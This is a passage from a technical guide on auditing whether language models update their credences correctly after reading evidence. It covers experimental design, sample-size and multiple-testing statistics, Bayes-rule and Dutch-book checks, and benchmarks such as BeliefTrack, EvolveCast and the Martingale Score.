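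With an open-weight model, the auditor can keep a copy, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends, so the model doesn't change between readings. The hardware can still matter, since Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers. With a closed model, the best protection is to run the arms in random order over the same hours. If the auditor measures every prior on Monday and every posterior on Friday, an unannounced update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the search tool.

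Finally, the question must not hint at the answer. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) contrasts a neutral instruction, to judge whether a text supports, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis, with one to focus on whether the text gives "enough support to make the hypothesis true". An auditor who asks "Does the new evidence show that the drug works?" is using the second kind. "Has your view changed?" is also leading, because it suggests that a change is expected. It is safest to use the same wording in every arm: "What is the probability that the following claim is true?"

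### Fixed articles or free searches

The auditor can give the model a fixed set of articles or let it choose its own searches. Fixed articles show how the model responds to evidence, because every run receives the same material. Free searches show how the whole system behaves in use, including any habit of making one-sided queries such as "drug prevents dementia success". But free searches also make it harder to tell whether a belief changed because of how the model searched or how it responded to the results. This problem grows with every step because each set of results also shapes the next query, as *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes for an agent that searches Wikipedia.

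Replaying a fixed sequence of articles lets the auditor separate the effect of how a model interprets articles from the effect of when it stops searching. The auditor records the model's credence after each article. Suppose its credence in the dementia claim starts at 0.30 and becomes 0.56, 0.45 and 0.40 after one, two and three articles. An agent that stops searching once it passes 0.50 will report 0.56, while one that always reads three articles will report 0.40. Both agents interpret each article identically, so the difference comes entirely from when they stop.

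In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (August 2026), Chhikara used this method to study how a confidence score affects the decision to search. Three models answered 2,457 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions require combining several facts. For each question, Chhikara prepared three batches of passages, mixing useful ones with plausible distractors. Each model gave an answer and a confidence score before seeing any passages and again after each batch.

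Two versions of a decision rule then ran on these stored answers, one using the model's stated confidence and the other using that confidence after calibration on separate questions. Both versions answered the question if confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise moved on to the next batch. If confidence was still too low after the third batch, they gave no answer. Since the answers and passages were identical, only the confidence score could cause a difference in results. Each cell in the table gives the result with stated confidence, then with calibrated confidence.

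| Model and dataset | Questions answered (%) | Accuracy when answering (%) | Correct answers, all questions (%) | Batches read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 100.0 → 55.7 | 42.1 → 83.1 | 42.1 → 46.3 | 0.07 → 2.44 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 99.7 → 7.3 | 15.9 → 45.5 | 15.9 → 3.3 | 0.26 → 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 99.6 → 88.5 | 70.9 → 89.0 | 70.7 → 78.7 | 0.44 → 1.43 |
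| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 91.4 → 36.0 | 49.9 → 80.3 | 45.6 → 28.9 | 1.16 → 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 99.9 → 95.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 | 60.9 → 75.9 | 0.42 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 95.4 → 65.3 | 43.7 → 59.5 | 41.7 → 38.8 | 1.10 → 2.14 |

Calibration made the rule more cautious. In every case, it raised the accuracy of the answers given, but on MuSiQue the rule withheld so many answers that the total number of correct ones fell. An auditor who compared only the final answers might have thought the models had changed.

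The stored answers also show how the evidence itself affected accuracy. On average, a new batch changed a wrong answer to a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer to a wrong one 3.6% of the time. Some of those changes may be noise, because Chhikara collected each answer only once.

Chhikara fitted the adjustment to answers given without passages, where it cut the average calibration error from between 25.5 and 44.2 points to 2.5 or less. After three batches, however, the adjusted scores were less accurate than the stated ones for all three models. Applying one adjustment to both the prior and the posterior before comparing them could therefore create an apparent belief shift.

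Chhikara notes that fixed passages cannot show how a different choice would have changed the next query. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) avoids this limitation by returning an agent to an earlier decision, restoring the state of its tools, making a different choice and letting the agent continue. This takes much more work because every alternative needs new searches and answers.

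The distinction between seeking evidence and reading it matters in practice. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trained agents to keep looking until they had enough evidence. On three benchmarks, the share of episodes in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12%, and from 36% to 74%. The training mainly changed when the agents stopped looking. Each step still yielded about as much evidence as before, and the agents' stated beliefs were not consistently more accurate.

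### How many claims the comparison needs

Suppose that when nothing has changed, the differences between paired readings have a standard deviation of 0.8 in log odds. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For independent claims, the standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for language models, gives:

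number of claims = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 125

Detecting a shift of 0.1 would take four times as many claims. Repeated readings can reduce the number needed. If the variation is all reading noise, averaging four readings of each claim in each arm halves the standard deviation, and about 31 claims are enough. But repetition doesn't reduce variation from real differences in how claims respond, so further readings help little once those differences account for most of the variation.

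Averaging the changes without regard to direction is risky, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 produces an average absolute change of about 0.64 by itself. A report that "credences moved by 0.64 on average after the search" could therefore describe a model that learned nothing. A real shift of 0.2 in every claim would raise the figure only to 0.66.

The signed average, by contrast, can miss changes that cancel out. If half of the claims rise by 1 and the other half fall by 1, it stays at zero, while the average absolute change rises to 1.08, far above the noise floor. In one of Paturi and colleagues' comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 86 correct answers and gained 74 when the conversation already included a use of the tool. Its total number of correct answers fell by only 12, although 160 answers had changed. Because they ran each question only once per condition, it is unknown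 how many of the 160 would have changed without the earlier tool use.

The auditor should therefore report both averages next to their noise floors. A second signed average is also useful when the articles support some claims and oppose others. It counts changes towards the articles' conclusions as positive, so it detects a pull in that direction rather than the general push towards "true" that the ordinary signed average detects.

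### Related claims are not independent

The figure of 125 assumes independent claims, but a claim, its negation and its stronger and weaker versions tend to move together. If there are m claims in each group and their shifts have a correlation of r, then:

effective number = number of claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 120 claims come in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they are equivalent to 48 independent claims. The smallest shift the audit can reliably detect then rises from 0.20 to 0.32. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this dependence from the data, and found that they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors on one reading test. The auditor should reverse the sign of shifts on negated claims before averaging, because otherwise a consistent change in belief will cancel out.

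A more serious problem is that all the on-topic claims concern one drug. If their shifts have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, 60 claims provide less information than five independent ones, and adding more claims about the drug can never raise the equivalent number above five. The 60 claims are enough to judge what happened with these claims and these articles, where the main uncertainty is reading noise. To conclude that the model overreacts to medical news in general, the auditor needs to test claims about more drugs.

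### Choosing the tests and the smallest important shift

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing has changed. Testing 120 claims this way would produce about six false alarms. The usual remedy is to choose the main comparisons in advance and apply a correction to all of them. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every comparison run, so that nobody can correct for only the ones they report.

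When a study makes several comparisons, Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm. With five p-values, it compares the smallest with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. If the five p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.040 and 0.300, two findings pass under Holm's method and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method suits the few comparisons between arms, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for individual claims to examine further.

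Before seeing the results, the auditor should also decide the smallest shift that matters. In the earlier prescribing example, a fall of 0.25 in log odds lowers a model's probability from 0.30 to the doctor's threshold, so 0.2 is a sensible limit. Kaplan set such a limit before running the study of modified models, but not before the later study of behaviour.

With a fixed limit, an auditor can show that a placebo had no important effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find one. To show this, the 90% interval for the average shift must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose the neutral text produces an average shift of 0.05, with the same standard deviation of 0.8. With 125 independent claims, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.17, and the auditor can treat the effect as negligible. With only 30, it runs from −0.19 to 0.29, so the text may have moved the model by more than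 the limit.

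## Checking updates against Bayes' rule

A controlled comparison can measure how far the articles moved the model's credence, but not how far they should have moved it. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which the drug example assumed to be 3. A real audit needs an estimate of this ratio, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model.

### Asking before showing

Before the model has seen any article, the auditor asks a conditional question: "Suppose a news search finds an article about a trial in which this drug seemed to work. What is the probability that the claim is true?" In a separate call, the auditor shows the model such an article and asks for its credence in the usual way. If the answers are 0.56 and 0.90, they differ by 1.95 in log odds, the same excess as before. This time the auditor doesn't need an outside estimate of the article's strength, because the model's conditional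 credence is the standard of comparison.

A longer version calculates the conditional credence from three answers. The auditor asks for the prior, the chance that a search finds such an article if the claim is true, and the chance that it finds one if the claim is false. Answers of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 give a conditional credence of 0.56 by Bayes' rule.

This version is uninformative when models give extreme answers, so evidence of moderate strength makes a harder test. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated an experiment on human judgement with GPT-4o and Claude. It reports that 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, which happens when a model assigns the evidence zero probability under the alternative hypothesis. An infinite ratio makes the calculated posterior 100% whatever the prior was. GPT-4o also reported posteriors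 of at least 95% in 75.4% of cases, and Claude in 89.3%, so the reported and calculated figures were bound to be close in most cases.

### A bet against a model that breaks the rule

The classic reason the two answers should agree is the diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets at different times that are each fair by the bettor's own credences but together guarantee a loss. Lewis (2010), in *Why conditionalize?*, explains that he wrote up the argument in 1972 as a course handout and that Paul Teller then published it with his permission.

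Suppose the model has a prior of 0.30 and the likelihoods above. It then expects the search to find an encouraging article with probability 0.16, and its conditional credence is exactly 0.5625. But whenever an article turns up, it moves to 0.90. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three trades:

- Before the search, the bookmaker pays the model $56.25 for a ticket worth $100 if the drug works. If the search finds no article, they cancel this trade.
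- Also before the search, the model pays the bookmaker $5.40 for a ticket worth $33.75 if the search finds an article.
- If an article turns up, the model buys back the $100 ticket for $90.

If there is no article, the model has lost $5.40. If there is one, the model has collected $56.25 and $33.75, which is exactly the $90 it now pays to get the ticket back, so it has again lost $5.40. Whether the drug works makes no difference. In general:

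sure loss = P(E) × |new credence − conditional credence| × stake

Here that is 0.16 × 0.3375 × $100. If the model moved too little instead of too much, the bookmaker would reverse the trades.

According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Lewis proved that every rule other than Bayesian updating is vulnerable to a Dutch book in certain natural learning situations. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) gives the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone who announces that they will follow Bayes' rule. It also credits the philosopher Bas van Fraassen with the objection that the bookmaker has to know the bettor's rule in advance, so a bettor can avoid the guaranteed loss by not announcing one. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* agrees that someone who merely picks new credences after learning something is not vulnerable.

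A language model can't easily use this escape. Its weights are fixed, so anyone with access can show an article to one copy and then bet against another. If the model's answers varied randomly, its loss would no longer be certain, but it would still lose on average.

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate the largest share of a bettor's wealth that a bookmaker can take for certain. This share is D ÷ (1 + D), where D is the gap between the bettor's present credence and the average credence the bettor expects to have later. If the drug model correctly falls to 0.25 when the search finds nothing, that average is 0.354, D is 0.054, and the bookmaker can take about 5%. They stress that the loss does not show that either credence is inaccurate. The loss also need not affect a decision. The doctor in the earlier example prescribes when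 the credence is above 0.25, and so would prescribe at either 0.56 or 0.90.

### When a mismatch is innocent

The most common innocent explanation is that the model received more information than E. The conditional question mentioned only a trial in which the drug seemed to work, while the article might add that the trial had 40 patients and that the manufacturer paid for it. If articles like that have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the right posterior is 0.39, so a model that gave 0.56 in answer to the conditional question and 0.39 after reading the article has made no mistake.

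The auditor can remove this difference by putting the whole article inside the supposition: "Suppose a search returned the following article." But a model that overreacts to vivid text will then probably overreact in both answers, and the check will miss it, so it seems best to run both versions. The version with the short description can expose an overreaction to the text, and the version with the full article shows whether a gap was due to details the description left out. Both versions should state the search query, since an encouraging article is weaker evidence if the query was one-sided.

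The model may also have answered a different question. Given the wording "if a trial had succeeded", it may imagine another world, whereas the auditor wants to know what it would conclude on learning that a trial did succeed. It might also confuse the probability of the claim given the article with the probability of both together, which is only 0.09 here. Or the conditional question might suggest a possibility that the model had not considered. These explanations are needed only if the average gap exceeds the noise floor.

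### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* applies the longer version of the check on a large scale, using token probabilities instead of stated numbers. One of its categories is novelists. The experimenters measure how probable a model finds "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as continuations of "My favourite author is", both alone and after a piece of evidence such as "I prefer reading social observers." They also measure how probable the model finds the evidence after each author's name. For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x:

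expected update = log [P(x | c₁) ÷ P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) ÷ P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) ÷ P(c₂)]

If the model assigns the sentence three times as much probability after "Jane Austen" as after "Shakespeare", the expected update towards Austen is ln 3, or 1.10. If the odds of Austen against Shakespeare rise from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across the dataset. GPT-4o wrote the options, evidence and opening conversation for ten categories, which produced 6,460 combinations.

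The study covered five families of base models, which are trained only to predict text, with up to about 14 billion parameters. The table compares a small and a large model from each family. The slope is for the line relating observed updates to expected ones, and it equals 1 for a model that follows Bayes' rule.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Coefficient | Slope | Right direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
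| GPT-2 (0.1 → 1.6) | 0.477 → 0.595 | 0.351 → 0.329 | 64.4 → 67.9 |
| Pythia (0.2 → 12.0) | 0.505 → 0.681 | 0.340 → 0.396 | 63.7 → 73.7 |
| Falcon 3 (1.7 → 10.3) | 0.594 → 0.688 | 0.295 → 0.352 | 70.4 → 74.3 |
| Llama 3 (1.2 → 8.0) | 0.658 → 0.739 | 0.381 → 0.457 | 73.8 → 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3.1 → 14.8) | 0.667 → 0.743 | 0.390 → 0.482 | 74.3 → 75.8 |

Larger models were more consistent. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of model size. This correlation doesn't measure how well any one model updates. Even the model with the best coefficient in the table, 0.743, updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

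The slopes are low enough to change credences noticeably. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama's slope of 0.457, evidence to which the model itself assigns a likelihood ratio of 3 has the effect of a ratio of about 1.65. A credence of 0.30 would rise to 0.41 instead of 0.56. Some of the shortfall may come from the method. Slopes were lower when the evidence was improbable as text, as many of the evidence sentences were. Noise in the expected updates would also lower the slope. If half of their variation were noise, even a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of only 0.5.

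### Why a high correlation is not enough

A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or height. Suppose three pieces of evidence should produce updates of −1, 0 and 1, and a model makes updates of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The correlation is 1, but the model responds half as strongly as it should and updates upwards by 0.3 when the evidence is neutral.

The choice of measure can also affect whether larger models appear more consistent with Bayes' rule. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr earlier found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* suggests that they found none because they measured errors rather than correlation, and that measuring errors may penalise models that make more confident predictions.

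An auditor can separate these faults by fitting one equation to many updates:

posterior log odds = a × prior log odds + b × log likelihood ratio + c

Under Bayes' rule, a and b are 1 and c is 0. If a is below 1, the model gives its prior too little weight. If b is below 1, it gives the evidence too little weight. If c is positive, it shifts towards "true" regardless of the evidence.

In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026) fitted a similar equation with a single coefficient for the prior and the evidence together. They asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and several other models for probabilities on 4,975 reasoning problems, before and after giving them evidence such as a verifier's scores. The equation explained about 76% of the variation on average, so the models' changes were fairly regular.

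Belief changes that follow a regular pattern can still be wrong. With a coefficient of 0.8, a credence of 0.30 would rise to 0.34 after evidence that favours neither side, because the model has shrunk its prior towards 0.50. A single coefficient can't distinguish shrinking the prior from discounting the evidence. The verifier's scores also weren't true likelihood ratios, so a coefficient other than 1 doesn't by itself show a violation of Bayes' rule.

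### Good arithmetic with bad likelihoods

A model can pass every test so far and still be badly wrong about the drug. Suppose it believes that a search finds an encouraging article for 63% of true claims and 3% of false ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 21. Its credence conditional on finding such an article is 0.90, and it answers 0.90 after reading one, so no bookmaker can exploit it. But if the real figures are 30% and 10%, the correct ratio is 3, and the model's is seven times too high.

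Detecting unjustified belief change requires a standard from outside the model. Sometimes a very rough standard is enough, such as the rule that irrelevant evidence should not change a credence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-4o science questions with different kinds of accompanying text. Its average confidence rose from 0.925 with no text to 0.986 with a helpful passage, as one would expect, but fell to 0.861 with a passage belonging to another question.

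Experimenters can check a model's updates against an exact standard if they invent the world it reasons about. *From Prompts to Posteriors* uses fictional protein classes, with made-up names, properties and laboratory tests linked by randomly chosen probabilities. A model can't have read about these proteins, and the experimenters can calculate the correct posterior after each test result. Models without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the posterior exactly in the simpler worlds and remained consistent over ten or more results. With a tool for running code, they also came close in worlds too complicated for an exact formula. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) also uses exact posteriors, for reports that depend on one another.

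### Staying, updating and ignoring noise

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeliefTrack, a benchmark with two closed worlds, in which the full list of possible answers is known. In the Rule Discovery world, a hidden rule such as "the numbers are in ascending order" determines whether three numbers get a yes or a no. In the Circuit Diagnosis world, the model uses meter readings to work out which part of a circuit has failed. After each piece of evidence, the model lists every rule or fault that is still possible, and a program checks the list. The lists don't include probabilities, so BeliefTrack can't detect an update that goes in the right direction but too far.

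It distinguishes three failures. In a failed stay, new evidence only repeats information the model already has, but the model changes its list anyway. In a failed update, a correction replaces an earlier piece of evidence and the model doesn't revise its list properly. In a failed isolation, the model gives the right list on the evidence alone but a wrong one after someone adds irrelevant pressure, such as an appeal to authority. In the drug audit, a failed update would be a credence that stays at 0.56 after the journal withdraws the trial, instead of returning to about 0.30.

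Xu and colleagues then trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding lists that overlapped with the correct one. The table shows the failure rates of Qwen3.5-9B before and after training on Rule Discovery alone.

| Failure | Rule Discovery, before → after (%) | Circuit Diagnosis, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 47.0 → 6.0 | 43.2 → 20.0 |
| Update | 60.0 → 8.0 | 62.7 → 21.4 |
| Isolation | 83.7 → 18.6 | 95.4 → 34.9 |

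Failures also became less common in the world the model had not trained on, and isolation improved even though the training examples contained no noise. Across two models and both kinds of training, failure rates fell by an average of 70.9%. Instructing the models to track the evidence carefully helped much less and sometimes made them worse.

The starting rates look worse than a user's typical experience, because a test case counted as a failure if any of several repeated runs failed. For example, a model that fails in 20% of runs would fail 67% of cases if each case had five independent runs. The isolation figures for this model also come from only 43 cases in each world.

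Xu and colleagues also tried steering. They took the average difference between the activations of a trained model and an untrained one, and added it to the untrained model's activations while it ran. This reduced failures by an average of 46.1% across the two worlds without changing the untrained models' weights, although computing the difference requires a trained model.

### Equal answers with different evidence behind them

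Two models can give the same correct probability and still respond differently to the next piece of evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses of an unfamiliar coin should give the next toss a 0.50 chance of heads, and so should someone who has seen 20 heads in 40. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the present prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. They gave models a record of coin tosses, either written out or summarised as counts, and then the same 16 new tosses in each case. By varying the proportions of heads, they could fit an equation to the answers:

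answer = c + a × old proportion + S × new proportion

weight = 16 × a ÷ S

For a perfect Bayesian who has seen 64 old tosses, a is 0.78 and S is 0.195, so the weight is 64. Nine open-weight models gave the 64 tosses a weight between 20 and 53 when the tosses were written out, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarised. Models with 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. The largest model gave a summary of 64 tosses a weight of 9 when asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and 25 when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

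Li and colleagues propose that the models re-estimate the weight of their evidence from whatever text they can see, instead of keeping a count. Their results with reasoning support this. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and they then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

Beliefs produced by steering gave way even more easily to new evidence. In two 8-billion-parameter models, a single change to the activations produced the same prediction as a real record of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12% of the steered shift in the prediction remained in one model and at most 24% in the other, compared with just over 40% of the shift produced by real records. A neutral passage of the same length left the steered prediction in place, so the decline came from the new evidence and not from the added text.

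For a single true-or-false claim, such as the dementia claim, and independent reports, Bayes' rule needs only the current credence and the new report's likelihood ratio. Another article with a likelihood ratio of 3 should take any model from 0.56 to 0.79, however it got to 0.56. When a model estimates a rate, such as the share of patients who benefit, the amount of earlier evidence also matters. One more trial should change the estimate much less if the model has already read ten trials than if it has read only one. An auditor can test this by adding the same extra trial after the full reports and again after a summary of them. This test is especially worthwhile for assistants that replace old search results with summaries to save space.

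### Training on Bayesian answers

Models can learn from examples to update their beliefs better, though a score on their final answers doesn't show what they have learned. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. It should use these preferences to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time.

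One version of Gemma-2 9B was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, including its mistakes, and another on the flights that users really preferred. The Bayesian-trained version matched the program's best recommendation 84% of the time and the other version 69%, compared with 33% for guessing. Early in a conversation, the evidence often doesn't reveal users' true preferences, but the program's recommendations still show what a careful reader would conclude from it.

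Probes could read the user's likely preferences from the activations of both versions, and more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. To test whether the models used this information, the experimenters mixed in activations typical of a different preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The Bayesian-trained version scored 0.77, while the other scored 0.52, which is close to chance.

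Tsvilodub and colleagues then passed the preferences they had read from each model to a program that calculated exactly which flight best matched them. This raised the Bayesian-trained version's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, compared with 9 for the other version. The Bayesian-trained version was therefore making good use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors probably came from the beliefs. An auditor can use this test to find out whether a wrong answer comes from a bad update or from failing to use a good update properly. The experiments cover one task, so they don't show that a model trained this way would interpret medical news better.

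### Forecasts revised after news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) uses human forecasters as the standard because news about real events has no exact posterior. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs, each matching a question from the forecasting site Metaculus with a news report. A model gives one forecast as of the question's date and then, given the report's headline, another as of the report's date. The benchmark compares the change between the two with the change in Metaculus's combined human forecast over the same period. Scoring against the final outcome instead would reward a model that moved to 0.99 on weak evidence and happened to be right.

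The models, which had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, changed their forecasts much less than the human forecasters did. Their stated forecasts went the same way as the humans' (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of cases. They agreed with the humans more often when asked only whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, with the best model agreeing 49% of the time. Giving the models all the news since the forecasting question opened, instead of one report, reduced agreement for the two larger reasoning models.

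Some of the models' apparent resistance to updating may come from the scale. They answered with a whole number from 1 to 10, so they could not express a rise from 60% to 65%, while the benchmark counted even the smallest change in the human forecast. The human forecast is also an imperfect guide to how much a headline should change a forecast, because the forecasters had read other news and one another's comments. EvolveCast is better at showing whether a model responds to news at all than at measuring the size of its error.

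### Results on current large models

Most of these numbers come from small or old models. The largest models had about 14 billion parameters in the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient results, 8 billion in EvolveCast, and 9 billion in the flight experiments. BeliefTrack's training results come from models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. However, Xu and colleagues ran a pilot on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, using 135 Rule Discovery examples with added noise, and all three models made substantial errors.

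In the coin study, which has the most recent evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon both treated 64 tosses as worth about 64, whether written out or summarised. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full record. Li and colleagues could not switch off reasoning in Claude Opus 5.5, so its good result may depend on reasoning, as it did in the open-weight models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* also found that good results depended on reasoning. An auditor should therefore test updates with the reasoning setting that users will have, because a model that updates correctly when it can write out the counts may go wrong in a product that makes it answer at once.

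## Checking whether updates can be predicted in advance

Under Bayes' rule, a model's present credence in a claim should not predict whether its next update will raise or lower that credence on average. If a search can be expected to raise the credence, it should already be higher. An auditor can test this from the credences alone, whereas comparing each update with Bayes' rule directly would require the correct likelihood ratio, which nobody knows for a real news article.

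### Why the expected change is zero

Suppose a model thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a search will find an encouraging article about the drug. If it does, the model will give the dementia claim a credence of 0.8, and if not, 0.3. With H for the claim and E for finding the article, the law of total probability determines the prior:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

P(H) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.50

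The credence starts at 0.50 and has a 0.4 chance of rising by 0.3, to 0.80, and a 0.6 chance of falling by 0.2, to 0.30. The expected rise and the expected fall are both 0.12, so the expected change is zero. This is the martingale property, which means that the expected future credence equals the present one. If a model gave a prior of 0.40 with the same chances and the same two final credences, its expected future credence would still be 0.50, which is 0.10 above its prior.

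The property holds for probabilities but not for log odds. In this example, the expected log odds rise by 0.05 even though the model has made no mistake. Tests therefore use probabilities.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the same principle its other common name. Its main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote about witch trials in 1631. The accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be good, so they would become more confident whatever they learned. An auditor can look for this fault by comparing a search that finds a supporting article with one that finds none. If the model's credence rises in both cases, it has broken the rule, however strong the article is.

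The essay also argues that nobody can rationally expect a search for confirming evidence to raise their credence on average. If a model's priors are sound but its credences tend to rise after one-sided searches, it is not accounting for how it chose its queries.

An update only has to be unpredictable from what the model knew beforehand. An auditor who has read the article can often predict the update, but this doesn't mean the model is at fault. For the same reason, the test should exclude claims drawn from the articles. It should also use sources on many topics, because updates on claims about one drug tend to be correlated.

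### When a predictable change is reasonable

Van Fraassen proposed a stronger requirement in 1984, the reflection principle:

P(H | my credence in H tomorrow will be x) = x

Under the reflection principle, someone who knew that they would have a credence of 0.56 tomorrow should have it today. Averaging over every credence they might have tomorrow gives the martingale property, which is that today's credence should equal the expected value of tomorrow's. According to *Reflections on Reflection* (1994), van Fraassen defended the principle with a diachronic Dutch book, while David Christensen and others attacked it for having unacceptable consequences. For example, if you know that a skilled swindler will convince you tomorrow that an investment is safe, you shouldn't believe it today, even though the principle implies that you should.

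Expected memory loss is another exception. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) restricts reflection to learning and other favourable changes, and proposes a separate, backward-looking principle for forgetting. Language models forget when software deletes old search results to save space. A model that has read ten good trials might give the drug claim a probability of 0.95, then return to 0.30 once the reports are deleted. The fall is predictable, but 0.30 may be the right probability given what is left in the prompt. To keep forgetting out of the test, the auditor should make sure that everything in the prompt at the first measurement is still there at the second.

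### The Martingale Score

An auditor sees only one outcome of each search, so testing the property takes many claims. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a line that predicts the change in credence from the prior:

change = M × prior + constant

The score is the slope, M, which should be zero if the priors don't predict the changes. A positive slope means that, relative to the average change, high credences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative slope means that credences tend to move back towards the middle, as they do when a model overreacts to new information.

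The experiments used forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and questions about whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered with no special instructions, or with instructions either to think critically or to argue only for their existing view.

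When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. All three exceptions were in paper review when models had to argue for their existing view, which is surprising because that instruction should encourage entrenchment. The average score for a single step of reasoning was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. At 0.037 per step, credences of 0.70 and 0.30 would move 0.015 further apart after one step, and the gap would grow from 0.40 to about 0.58 after ten.

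Debates between two copies of a model produced less entrenchment overall. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

The credences came from a judge, GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the score may partly measure how far one-sided reasoning persuades GPT-4o. Ratings from other models and two people correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This shows that readers interpret the reasoning similarly, but not that the model doing the reasoning shares their credences.

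Settings with scores further from zero also had larger forecast errors. In step-by-step forecasting, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the value a forecaster gets by always answering 0.50. A score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. The association remained when He and colleagues controlled for factors such as the model and the instructions, though they did not find it for paper review alone. The association supports using the score as a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that entrenchment caused the errors.

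None of these models used a search engine. He et al. left external evidence to future work, partly because a search might return the answer directly. A model that entrenches its initial belief while reasoning alone may behave differently when it reads a news article.

### Noise looks like overreaction

A noisy reading of the prior pushes the score downwards. If a claim's first reading is too high by chance, the second will probably be lower, and if the first is too low, the second will probably be higher. High readings therefore tend to fall and low ones to rise, even if the model's credences have not changed. For a model that updates perfectly, the expected slope is:

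slope = −(noise variance) ÷ (variance of true priors + noise variance)

If the true priors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, the slope is −0.01 ÷ 0.0725, or −0.14. This is larger in magnitude than most of the scores He and colleagues found. But simple noise can't explain their positive scores, because it makes the slope negative.

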